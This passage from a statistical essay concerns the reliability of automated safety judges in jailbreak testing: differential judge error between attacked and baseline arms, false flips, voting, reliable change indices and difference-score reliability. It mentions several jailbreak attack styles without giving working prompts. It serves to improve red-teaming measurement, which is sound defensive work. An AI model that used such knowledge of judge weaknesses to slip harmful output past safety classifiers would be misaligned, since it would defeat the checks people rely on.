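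Now suppose an attack makes a model answer in the form of a story, and the true rate of harmful responses rises from 20% to 40%. If the two judges behaved as they did in this experiment, Llama Guard 3 would report an uplift of about 21 points, and the HarmBench classifier would report a *fall* of about 1 point. (With 50 responses in each class, a change of 0.24 is 12 responses, so these figures are rough.)

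Gao and Eiras and colleagues also found that harmless framing around unchanged harmful content can mislead judges into passing it.

#### Labelling each condition separately

The direct check is to have people label a sample of responses from each arm, including some that the judge passed, without telling them the arm or the judge's decision. Few studies do this. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) comes close, and describes the central question about a judge as "whether its error interacts with the manipulated factor". The study compared four versions of an image-based attack, and one person labelled 250 responses spread across them.

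The person and the judge agreed on 80% of the responses. In the basic version of the attack, the person called 41 of 69 responses harmful and the judge called 36 harmful. In a version with a more cluttered image, the person called 34 of 59 harmful and the judge called 36 harmful. The judge therefore understated the harm rate by 7 percentage points in the basic version and overstated it by 3 in the cluttered one, which shifted the measured difference between them by almost 11 points.

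The same comparison gave a 34-point effect on Gemma 3 4B, the model that responded most strongly. An error of 11 points would not reverse that effect, but it could eliminate some of the smaller effects on other models. The 11-point estimate is also uncertain. It comes from only 23 disagreements, with a standard error of roughly 8 points, in a sample that deliberately included extra borderline responses. A few dozen labels per condition can rule out a very large differential error, but not one of 10 points.

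People may also be less accurate in one arm than in the other. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that responses to attacked prompts are harder for both trained human annotators and automated judges to assess than responses to plain ones, especially when they are encoded or narrative. Having two people label each response and comparing their agreement between the arms would show whether the human labels are less reliable under attack.

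### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, makes the most alarming claim about judge error, that four safety judges were on average only slightly better than a coin toss. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, in plain form and under four attacks, and compared the judges' verdicts with about 6,600 human labels. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B. Gao measured 90% accuracy for the same classifier.

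Much of this gap probably comes from how the responses were chosen. Schwinn and colleagues screened all the responses with another automated judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT, and had people label only those it flagged. For the accuracy figures, they then balanced the data so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, which left 2,746 responses.

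The screening removed the ordinary refusals, which make up most of a typical test and are the easiest responses to grade. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 responses. If another judge is right on half of those 100 and on 99% of the other 900, its accuracy is 50% on the flagged responses and 94% on the full set. Schwinn and colleagues screened responses because one of their attacks makes up to 10,000 tries per prompt and nearly all of them fail. But StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in their data, and every harmful response it missed is absent. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the sensitivity or specificity of any judge across a whole arm.

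Still, the result is more than an artefact. In a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 50% means that Youden's J is zero. A second judge's verdict therefore did very little to separate harmful from harmless responses among those already flagged. Changing the cutoff didn't help much either. For one judge grading Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve, which measures this separation across all cutoffs, was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

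Flagged responses also determine the attack success rate. In one comparison, an attack that relies on a very large number of tries had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once Schwinn and colleagues discounted the false positives.

Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. The human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the information was wrong or wouldn't work in practice. The HarmBench classifier, as Davis and colleagues describe it, counts a response only if it substantively carries out the request. The labellers and the classifier could therefore disagree about a response that only partly answers the request.

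The paper also contains some numerical errors, though they matter less than the screening. It gives the number of human labels as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another. The first is probably right, because the research team labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers did 4,272, which add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages look swapped, since the paper also says that there were fewer responses at each higher level of severity. If so, only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were truly harmful. The average accuracy of the four judges is also inconsistent, at 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

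The most useful finding for paired tests is that accuracy depended heavily on the combination of model and attack. Plain requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama 3.1 8B but considerably easier for Gemma 27B, so a tester can't assume that the baseline arm is easier to judge.

### An audit that included unflagged responses

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a better idea of what screening leaves out. Biroli attacked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 10,000 random variations of each of 400 prompts and had two judges grade all 4 million responses. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of them, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the verdicts, including some that neither judge had flagged, and left out 37 unclear cases. Multiplying the share that was harmful in each group by the size of the group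 gives an estimate of how many harmful responses it contained:

| Flagged by | Responses | Harmful in labelled sample | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Granite only, 20 hardest prompts | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Granite only, other prompts | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
| HarmBench only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,000 |

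Only 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. Granite wrongly flagged only about 4% of safe responses, but there were so many safe responses that false positives outnumbered true positives by about six to one.

Biroli describes Granite as sensitive but imprecise, because it caught 85% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while HarmBench caught 30%. That comparison leaves out the harmful responses that both judges missed. In the table, those outnumber all the rest put together, and counting them would reduce Granite's sensitivity to about 17% and HarmBench's to about 6%. This estimate depends on just 3 harmful responses in a sample of 96, so the number that both judges missed could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 340,000. Even the low end would bring Granite's sensitivity down to roughly 35%. (Biroli counted partial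 and degraded harmful content as harmful, which probably adds to the number of misses.)

The estimated true rate of harmful responses is 3.7%, not far from Granite's 4.4%. The two rates are similar because Granite wrongly flagged about 150,000 safe responses but also missed a similar number of harmful ones. A judge can thus give a plausible overall rate even if most of its flags are wrong, and the two kinds of error might not balance in a different arm.

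Granite's mistakes were also unevenly spread. On the 20 hardest prompts, nearly all of its flags were false, so the measured jailbreak rate for those prompts was mostly Granite's false positive rate.

### What agreement among judges can show

Taking a majority vote among several judges works well if they make independent mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would then produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one judge.

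Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges often made the same mistakes. On several types of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels. They also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the mistakes were independent, this accuracy should have been about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. For three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, it fell to between 17% and 30%. The screening probably increased the overlap in mistakes, because every harmless response in the data had features that had already caused errors in StrongREJECT's scoring.

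Studies outside jailbreak testing point the same way. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open models judging pairs of responses were worth only about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In the formula, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.21. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/ρ, or about five. Mixing model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges on a language inference task. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

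Panels can still help if testers choose members with different weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was less sensitive to superficial wording than most individual judges, but it was still affected. Testers can also require unanimity, which raised precision to 88% in Biroli's audit. But the two judges agreed on only about 4,500 of the roughly 29,000 harmful responses that at least one of them had flagged.

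Low agreement isn't always a bad sign, either. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score 112 responses from 1 to 5. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which makes no difference to a harmful-or-safe label with a cutoff of 4. All three judges agreed on the four recorded jailbreaks. The disagreements about refusals would matter more for a difference in mean severity, where a one-point disagreement about a refusal counts as much as one about a harmful answer. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

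When judges disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreements are an easy way to find cases for human review. But a calibration set made up only of disagreements would miss the errors that the judges share, so it also needs a random sample of the responses on which they agree.

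## When a single prompt's flip can be believed

A flip depends on two verdicts, so the judge has two chances to create a false one. Suppose both responses to a prompt are truly safe and the judge has a false positive rate of *f*. A false upward flip happens when the judge passes the baseline response and flags the attacked one. A false downward flip is the reverse. Each has a probability of *f*(1 − *f*), so the chance of a false flip in either direction is

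$$2f(1-f)$$

With a false positive rate of 0.10, false flips occur on 18% of prompts whose responses are safe in both arms, 9% in each direction. For prompts whose responses are truly harmful in both arms, the same formula applies with the false negative rate in place of *f*. The automated evaluators behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses, which would produce false flips on 47% of safe prompts if the rate were the same in both arms.

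The formula assumes that the judge's errors are *independent given the truth*, meaning that once the true labels of both responses are known, a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on the other more or less likely. If the errors are positively correlated instead, false flips are less common. For example, a sensitive topic may lead the judge to flag safe responses in both arms, which produces no flip. A correlation of *r* between errors in the two arms multiplies the chance of a false flip by 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it.

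### Real and false flips among 400 prompts

Here is an invented test of 400 prompts, using a judge with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.15 in both arms. The rows show what truly happened, and the columns show what the judge would report on average:

| Truth | Prompts | Judged upward flip | Judged downward flip | Judged harmful in both | Judged safe in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
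| Safe in both | 318 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 3.2 | 257.6 |
| Upward flip | 62 | 47.4 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Downward flip | 2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Harmful in both | 18 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **400** | **78.4** | **33.4** | **21.6** | **266.6** |

Each cell is the number of prompts in the row multiplied by the probabilities of the two verdicts. The verdicts show a real upward flip only if the judge passes the safe baseline response (0.90) and flags the harmful response to the attack (0.85), so the expected count is 62 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 47.4. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

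The judge's labels show about 78 upward flips, of which 61% are real, and about 33 downward flips, of which only 5% are real. An engineer who trusted the downward flips would conclude that the attack often makes the model safer, but it did so on only 2 of the 400 prompts.

The average is much more reliable than a single prompt's flip. The measured uplift is 11.25 percentage points, against a true uplift of 15. An imbalance as large as 78 to 33 is also good evidence that the attack had an effect. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a similar contrast when GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same judge at temperature 0 moved the overall score by about one point but changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out.

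The share of upward flips that are real also depends on how well the attack works. If only 10 of the 400 prompts truly flipped upward, and the other 52 were safe in both arms, only 18% of the same judge's upward flips would be real. With 200 true upward flips, 89% would be real. A flip is therefore less likely to be real when the attack is weak or the model is resistant, even with the same judge.

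#### Using the downward flips as a gauge

Testers can use the number of downward flips (*c*) to roughly estimate how many of the upward flips (*b*) are false, without human labels. If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms and the attack rarely makes a harmful response safe, false flips should be about equally common in each direction. The share of upward flips that are real is then roughly (*b* − *c*)/*b*. In the example, this gives 57%, close to the true 61%.

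This shortcut fails when the judge's error rates differ between arms. Suppose the false positive rate is still 0.10 in the baseline arm but rises to 0.30 under attack. The judge would report about 136 upward flips and 27 downward ones. The shortcut would put the share of upward flips that are real at 80%, but the true share would be 35%. So a tester should use it only after checking the judge separately in each arm.

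### What repeated verdicts can fix

A tester could grade every response three times and take the majority verdict. If the errors are independent from one grading to the next, an error rate of *e* becomes

$$3e^2-2e^3$$

Taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.028 and the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.061. The share of observed upward flips that are real rises from 61% to 85%, and five verdicts would raise it to 95%. Even with three verdicts, only 16% of observed downward flips are real, because real downward flips are so rare.

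These gains shrink if the judge repeats its mistakes:

| Judge's mistakes | One verdict | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 61% | 85% | 95% |
| Half always repeat | 61% | 74% | 76% |
| All always repeat | 61% | 61% | 61% |

In the middle row, half of the judge's errors come from responses it always gets wrong, so the share can't rise above about 77% no matter how many times the tester regrades the responses.

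Some safety judges seem to be near the bottom row. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade a fixed set of responses five times, and its five verdicts agreed on 98.67% of them. Majority voting could therefore hardly change the results, whether or not the verdicts were right. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a judge called its behaviour unsafe and repeated the mistake in all three reruns. The verdict changed to safe only when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the judge's written policy.

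Voting also helps least on the minority of responses that produce most of the changed verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran several judges ten times on the same comparisons at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time on one benchmark, but about 40% of the time on the items where they flipped at all. If a judge is wrong 40% of the time on a particular response, a majority vote is still wrong 35% of the time with three votes and 32% with five. If the judge is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the result more likely to be wrong.

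Even if the three votes come from different judges, the judges can make the same mistakes, as described earlier. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed on a language inference item, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

### When a change in severity is large enough

With severity scores, a tester has to decide how large a change must be before it is believable. Psychotherapy researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether one patient has improved or whether the questionnaire is just noisy. Their usual tool is the *reliable change index*, which Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, define as

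$$RC=\frac{x_2-x_1}{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{2\,SE^2},\qquad SE=s\sqrt{1-r}$$

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two scores, *s* is the standard deviation of scores across people, and *r* is the reliability of the test. *SE*, the standard error of measurement, is the typical size of the error in one score. The difference contains two such errors, so *S*diff is √2 times *SE*.

In Jacobson and Truax's example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. *SE* is 3.35 and *S*diff is 4.74, so the index is 3.16. If errors are normally distributed, an unchanged patient would have an index beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so they conclude that this patient really changed.

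If a judge's scores on a 1 to 5 scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.75, *SE* is 0.6 and *S*diff is 0.85. A change must then exceed 1.96 × 0.85, or about 1.7 points, to be believed, which requires at least two points when scores are whole numbers. A one-point change has an index of only 1.18, and about 24% of unchanged prompts would show an apparent change at least that large.

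Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, classifies people as reliably improved, reliably deteriorated or indeterminate. "Indeterminate" suits one-point changes in a jailbreak test, because the prompt may well have changed but the two scores aren't enough to establish it.

#### Where the judge's error figure comes from

The index can only be as accurate as its *SE*. Blampied points out that a test's *SE* depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. Psychologists also disagree about which measure of reliability to use. Jacobson and Truax use test-retest reliability, which compares scores from two occasions.

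For an automated judge, test-retest reliability can be seriously misleading. A judge that always gives a response the same score has a test-retest reliability of 1 and an *SE* of zero, so even the smallest change would count as reliable, including one that comes entirely from a repeated mistake. Comparing the judge's scores with human ones is safer, because the spread of the differences between them includes repeated errors as well as random ones. (It also includes the humans' own errors, so it will be somewhat too large.)

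If the judge is less accurate under attack, each arm needs its own figure. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* gives a version that allows for this:

$$S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_0^2+SE_1^2}$$

If the *SE* is 0.5 for baseline responses and 1.0 for attacked ones, a change must exceed 2.2 points to be believed, so a two-point change would no longer be enough.

Scores on a five-point scale can't follow a normal distribution exactly. A judge can't score a plain refusal below 1, so its errors on refusals can only raise the score. Jacobson and Truax say it is unclear how well their method works when its assumption of normality fails. Testing many prompts also makes it likely that some will shift a lot through measurement error alone. With an *SE* of 0.6, about 2% of unchanged prompts would still move by two points or more, or about 7 out of 400.

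### Flips near the cut-off

Turning severity scores into labels makes some flips much less trustworthy than others. Suppose scores of 3 and above count as harmful, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 before it rounds the score to a whole number. A response whose true score is 1 has a 0.6% chance of being labelled harmful, while one whose true score is 2 has a 20% chance. The chance of a false flip is therefore about 1% if both of a prompt's responses have a true score of 1, but 32% if both have a true score of 2.

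A single false positive rate for the whole test hides this difference. Yorke measured something similar, using one run to see how strongly the judge preferred one answer and other runs to count changes in the outcome. It changed for 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the strongest preferences.

Jacobson and Truax suggest drawing a *band of uncertainty* around the cut-off and treating scores inside it as unclassified. When they applied the band to 30 couples who had received marital therapy, the share classified as recovered fell from 33% to 20%, and 14 couples were left unclassified. A jailbreak test with many partial or hedged responses could lose a similar share of its labels, but those labels were not very informative to begin with.

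Their full method requires a change that is reliable and crosses the cut-off. A move from 2 to 3 crosses the cut-off but isn't reliable, and a move from 3 to 5 is reliable but doesn't cross it.

The size of a change also doesn't show how much it matters, because the steps on the scale need not be equal. On the human labelling scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, 2 is an indirect refusal and 3 is partial compliance, so the model starts to help at 3. A 4 is compliance with reservations and a 5 is full compliance, so going from 4 to 5 may only mean dropping a disclaimer, yet it also counts as one point. Yorke notes that equal spacing is a choice, and that the Arena-Hard benchmark itself counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win. Reporting that a prompt went from 2 to 3 is therefore more useful than reporting a change of one point.

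### Choosing which flips to send to people

The 400-prompt table also shows where human review would find the most real flips. Reviewing all 78 upward flips would confirm about 47 of the 62 real ones. The next best group to review is the 22 prompts that the judge labelled harmful in both arms, because about 5 of them are real upward flips whose baseline response the judge wrongly flagged. These 100 reviews would find about 53 real flips. The 267 prompts judged safe in both arms contain only about 8 more.

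When there are too many flips to review, a tester can narrow them down as follows:

1. Grade both responses of each flipped prompt again. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns. Count only the new verdicts, because the tester picked these prompts for what the old ones showed. If errors were fully independent, about 44 of the 78 upward flips would survive a new majority of three, and 98% of the survivors would be real. About 4 real flips would drop out, so the rest should move down the queue and not be thrown away.
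2. Grade the surviving flips with reworded or reordered instructions that mean the same thing. This can expose some of the mistakes that plain reruns repeat.
3. Put the flips with the most dangerous responses first, followed by those near the cut-off or with split verdicts. For severity scores, a looser threshold than 1.96 makes sense here, since a person will check the result. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* lists 1.65 and 0.994 as alternatives. With an *SE* of 0.6, these correspond to changes of 1.4 and 0.8 points, so the second would send one-point changes to review.
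4. Add a random sample of the flips that looked stable and of the prompts that didn't flip, to catch repeated mistakes and missed flips.
5. Hide the arm and the judge's verdict from reviewers, and let them mark a response as ambiguous. If the judge is wrong on a clear case, the judge needs fixing. If people can't agree either, the definition of harm probably does.

Human review can establish that the two responses really differ, but not that the attack caused the difference, because the model might have given either response by chance. Regrading the same responses can't rule out chance, so the tester needs to generate several new ones to both versions of the prompt. Latif and colleagues tested the same models twice on 200 prompts, with one response per prompt and no deliberate randomness in the sampling. One retrained model's unsafe rate was 3 points above the original model's in the first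 run and 5.5 points below it in the second. They switched to eight responses per prompt for their main results.

Corrected labels from this kind of review shouldn't go straight back into the average. If a tester removed the 31 false upward flips from the example but left the 33 downward flips alone, the uplift would fall from 11.25 points to 3.5, further from the true value of 15.

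## Why difference scores can be unreliable, and when it matters

In the 400-prompt example, labels that were often wrong about individual prompts still gave a useful estimate of the average uplift. Psychologists have argued about a similar contrast since the 1950s. When they test people before and after a treatment and subtract one score from the other, the difference is often much less reliable than either score. Many textbooks have treated this as a reason to distrust such differences altogether. How far that advice applies to a jailbreak test depends on whether the tester wants to measure an average, tell prompts apart or rank models.

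### Where the unreliability comes from

Let $Y_1$ be a prompt's attacked score and $Y_0$ its baseline score. Each is a true score plus an error, so the difference is

$$D=Y_1-Y_0=(T_1-T_0)+(E_1-E_0)$$

Classical test theory assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Let σ₁² and σ₀² be the variances of the observed scores across prompts, *r*₁ and *r*₀ their reliabilities, and ρ the correlation between the arms. The true variance is then *r*₁σ₁² in the attacked arm and *r*₀σ₀² in the baseline arm. Because the errors are unrelated, the two arms vary together only through their true scores, and that covariance is ρσ₁σ₀. Dividing the true variance of the difference by its observed variance gives its reliability:

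$$r_D=\frac{r_1\sigma_1^2+r_0\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}$$

If the two variances are equal, this simplifies to

$$r_D=\frac{\bar r-\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the two reliabilities.

Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so each contains 0.2 of error variance. If their correlation is 0.6, the difference has a variance of 0.8. Error makes up 0.4 of that, so the reliability is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.7, the variance falls to 0.6 but the error is still 0.4, so the reliability drops to 0.33. Subtraction removes the true variation that the two scores share but keeps the errors from both. Removing that shared variation makes the average difference more precise, but it can also make the individual differences less reliable.

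Textbooks often show how *r*<sub>D</sub> changes with the reliability of the scores while holding ρ fixed. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object that a noisier test also lowers the observed correlation. They hold the correlation between the true scores fixed instead. If that correlation is τ and both scores have the same variance and reliability *r*, the formula becomes

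$$r_D=\frac{r(1-\tau)}{1-r\tau}$$

A reliability of 0.8 and an observed correlation of 0.6 imply a τ of 0.75. The two approaches then give different answers for better and worse judges:

| Reliability of each score | *r*<sub>D</sub> with ρ fixed at 0.6 | *r*<sub>D</sub> with τ fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The right-hand column is the one to use when deciding whether to pay for a better judge. It shows a smaller benefit from improving the judge and less damage from a poor one.

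### The advice to abandon gain scores

In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) derived a regression formula that estimates a student's true gain from both test scores, which together contain information that is lost when one is subtracted from the other. He also gave an example in which simple subtraction estimated the gain poorly. McNemar proposed a similar approach in 1958.

The same is true of labels. In the 400-prompt example, a pair the judge labels harmful in both arms has a difference of 0, but its expected true change is +0.24 because the judge may have wrongly flagged a safe baseline response. A pair the judge labels a downward flip has a difference of −1, but its expected true change is only −0.02.

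Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, refined Lord's estimate and then advised against using it for most purposes. One of their objections is that an error in the initial score also enters the difference, with the opposite sign. If a judge scores a baseline response too low, the prompt's uplift looks too high. A tester who picks the prompts with the largest differences will therefore pick too many whose baseline the judge scored too low. They concluded that researchers interested in gains should usually "frame their questions in other ways".

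But for one group measured before and after a treatment, Cronbach and Furby say that the difference between the two sample means is the best available estimate of the average true change. Estimating each individual's true gain and averaging the results would give the same number. Their criticism applies to finding the most affected prompts, or to treating uplift as a measure of a model's "susceptibility", and much less to asking whether an attack works on average.

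### An unreliable difference can give a precise average

Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, made what sounds like an absurd claim: a test for a treatment effect has the most power when the reliability of the differences is zero. (*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists.)

The claim makes sense once we separate the two sources of variance. The uncertainty of an average depends on how much the observed differences vary in total, including any true variation in how much people change. If everyone changes by the same amount, there is no true variation, so the reliability is zero. But there is also less total variance, which makes the average easier to detect. Here are four invented cases in which an attack raises mean severity by 0.3 points across 100 prompts:

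| True variance of the change | Error variance | Reliability | Standard error of the average | Average ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

With error variance fixed at 1, the average difference becomes harder to detect as reliability rises from 0 to 0.75. When total variance is fixed at 4, the average is equally precise whether reliability is 0.75 or 0.25. Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, confirmed the paradox with power calculations. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the simplest explanation I know of in this literature, which is that power depends on the sum of true and error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio.

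A less noisy judge improves both, but more variation between prompts raises reliability and lowers power.

This treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. If the tester only wants the average for those 100 prompts, true variation between them adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is 0.10 in every row with an error variance of 1.

#### The 400 prompts again

To apply the formula to labels, we need a true score for each response, which classical test theory defines as the average label the judge would give over many independent gradings. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, that average is 0.85 for a harmful response and 0.10 for a safe one. The difference is Youden's J, 0.75, so the true-score variance is 0.75² times the variance of the correct labels.

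The correct differences in the example have a variance of 0.1375, which gives a true-score variance of 0.077. The observed differences have a variance of 0.267, so the reliability of the difference is about 0.29, which most psychologists would consider poor. Even so, the measured uplift of 11.25 percentage points is more than four times its standard error of 2.6 points.

The difference score is unreliable here mainly because the labels are unreliable. Their reliability is 0.48 in the attacked arm and 0.23 in the baseline arm, where false alarms outnumber truly harmful responses. The usual explanation, a high correlation between the two scores, accounts for little of the problem. The correlation is only 0.13, and even with no correlation the difference score's reliability would be just 0.38.

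Suppose an attack raises the probability of a harmful response from 0.1 to 0.3 on every prompt, and the judge is perfect. On average, 108 of the 400 prompts will flip upward and 28 downward, an uplift of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7. But a second run would flip a different set of prompts, because all of them are equally vulnerable. The differences therefore have zero reliability as a measure of which prompts are more vulnerable. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, give a similar example of six people with identical true scores and minuscule errors. The measurements are extremely precise, but their reliability is zero because there are no true differences between the people to detect.

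#### How far the paradox goes

The argument doesn't need an attack to affect every request equally. Few attacks do, and Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, similarly objected that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data. But Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, had already pointed out that zero reliability is only the extreme case of a continuous relationship.

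A noisy judge is still a problem. In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, John Overall emphasizes that the reliability of the original scores still matters, because noise in them weakens the correlation that makes subtraction useful. A tester estimating an average can ignore only the extra loss of reliability from subtracting.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found the same pattern in real data. They gave students standard psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it. They respond more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way. In the first study, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 without conflicting arrows and 0.66 with them, but the slowdown had a reliability of only 0.40. Another effect, the tendency to process a large shape faster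 than the small shapes it is made of, was highly robust on average, but its estimated reliability was zero.

Low reliability becomes a problem when a tester asks which prompts an attack affects most. Measurement error weakens any correlation between uplift and a feature of the prompts, such as their length. With a reliability of 0.29, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.27, even if the tester measured the feature perfectly. The tester would then need about 105 prompts, instead of 29, to detect the correlation with 80% power.

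### When the difference is reliable

Zimmerman and Williams argued in 1982 that gain scores can be highly reliable, and Rogosa and Willett made a similar case in 1983. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* describes the 1983 paper as an algebraic argument and a worked example against the "standard myth" that differences are always unreliable. Difference scores are reliable when true change varies enough relative to measurement error. It can easily vary that much when an attack works on some requests and fails on others.

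Assuming equal variances also makes differences look less reliable than they often are. Williams and Zimmerman note that when the two scores are equally reliable, the difference is least reliable if their variances are equal. An effective treatment often changes the spread of scores. For example, students who know almost nothing about a subject will get similar scores before a course and more varied ones afterwards. In one of Williams and Zimmerman's cases, the initial scores have a reliability of only 0.5, and the final scores have a reliability of 0.9 and a standard deviation ten times as large. With a true correlation of 0.5, the difference still has a reliability of 0.89.

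A jailbreak test on a well-trained model can look much like this. If the model refuses nearly every plain request, and the judge recognizes the refusals, the baseline labels hardly vary. The difference is then almost the same as the attacked label and about as reliable. Hedge and colleagues saw this with error rates on a task that asked people to identify small letters forming a larger one. Errors were uncommon when the letters matched, so the difference mostly reflected errors when they conflicted. Its reliability was 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the conflicting trials alone. (One extreme participant contributed to this, and without that person it was 0.74.)

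Even when a model refuses nearly every baseline prompt, the judge's false alarms can spoil this advantage. Suppose no baseline responses are harmful, 20% of attacked responses are, and the judge labels attacked responses as accurately as in the 400-prompt example. The attacked labels then have a reliability of 0.48. The difference has a reliability of 0.46 if the judge wrongly flags 1% of the baseline refusals, but only 0.32 if it wrongly flags 10%.

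#### Errors that the two arms share

The basic formula assumes that the two scores' errors are unrelated, but one judge usually grades both arms. Cronbach and Furby call such scores *linked*, and point out that differences between linked scores are usually more reliable than differences between independent ones, because the shared errors cancel in the subtraction.

Difference scores could be considerably more reliable if the judge's errors are positively correlated between arms. In the 400-prompt example, suppose this correlation is 0.5 whenever both responses deserve the same label. The share of variance in the observed differences that reflects true differences then rises from 0.29 to 0.41, and the standard error of the uplift falls from 2.6 points to 2.2.

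Errors that occur only in the attacked arm don't cancel in the difference. If they also repeat on every regrading, as the keyword matcher's mistakes about translations would, they can make an inaccurate measurement look reliable.

### Ranking models by uplift

Much of the old dispute came from mixing up two questions. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018), in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores*, trace several negative beliefs about change scores to a confusion between change within a person and differences in change between people. When a tester ranks models, each model takes the place of a person, and its uplift is one difference score. The reliability of the ranking depends on how much true uplift varies between models:

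$$r=\frac{S^2}{S^2+SE^2}$$

Here *S* is the standard deviation of true uplift across models, and *SE* is the standard error of each model's measured uplift. If every model's labels were as noisy as those in the 400-prompt example, the reliabilities would be:

| Spread of true uplift (*S*) | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 3 points | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
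| 1 point | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

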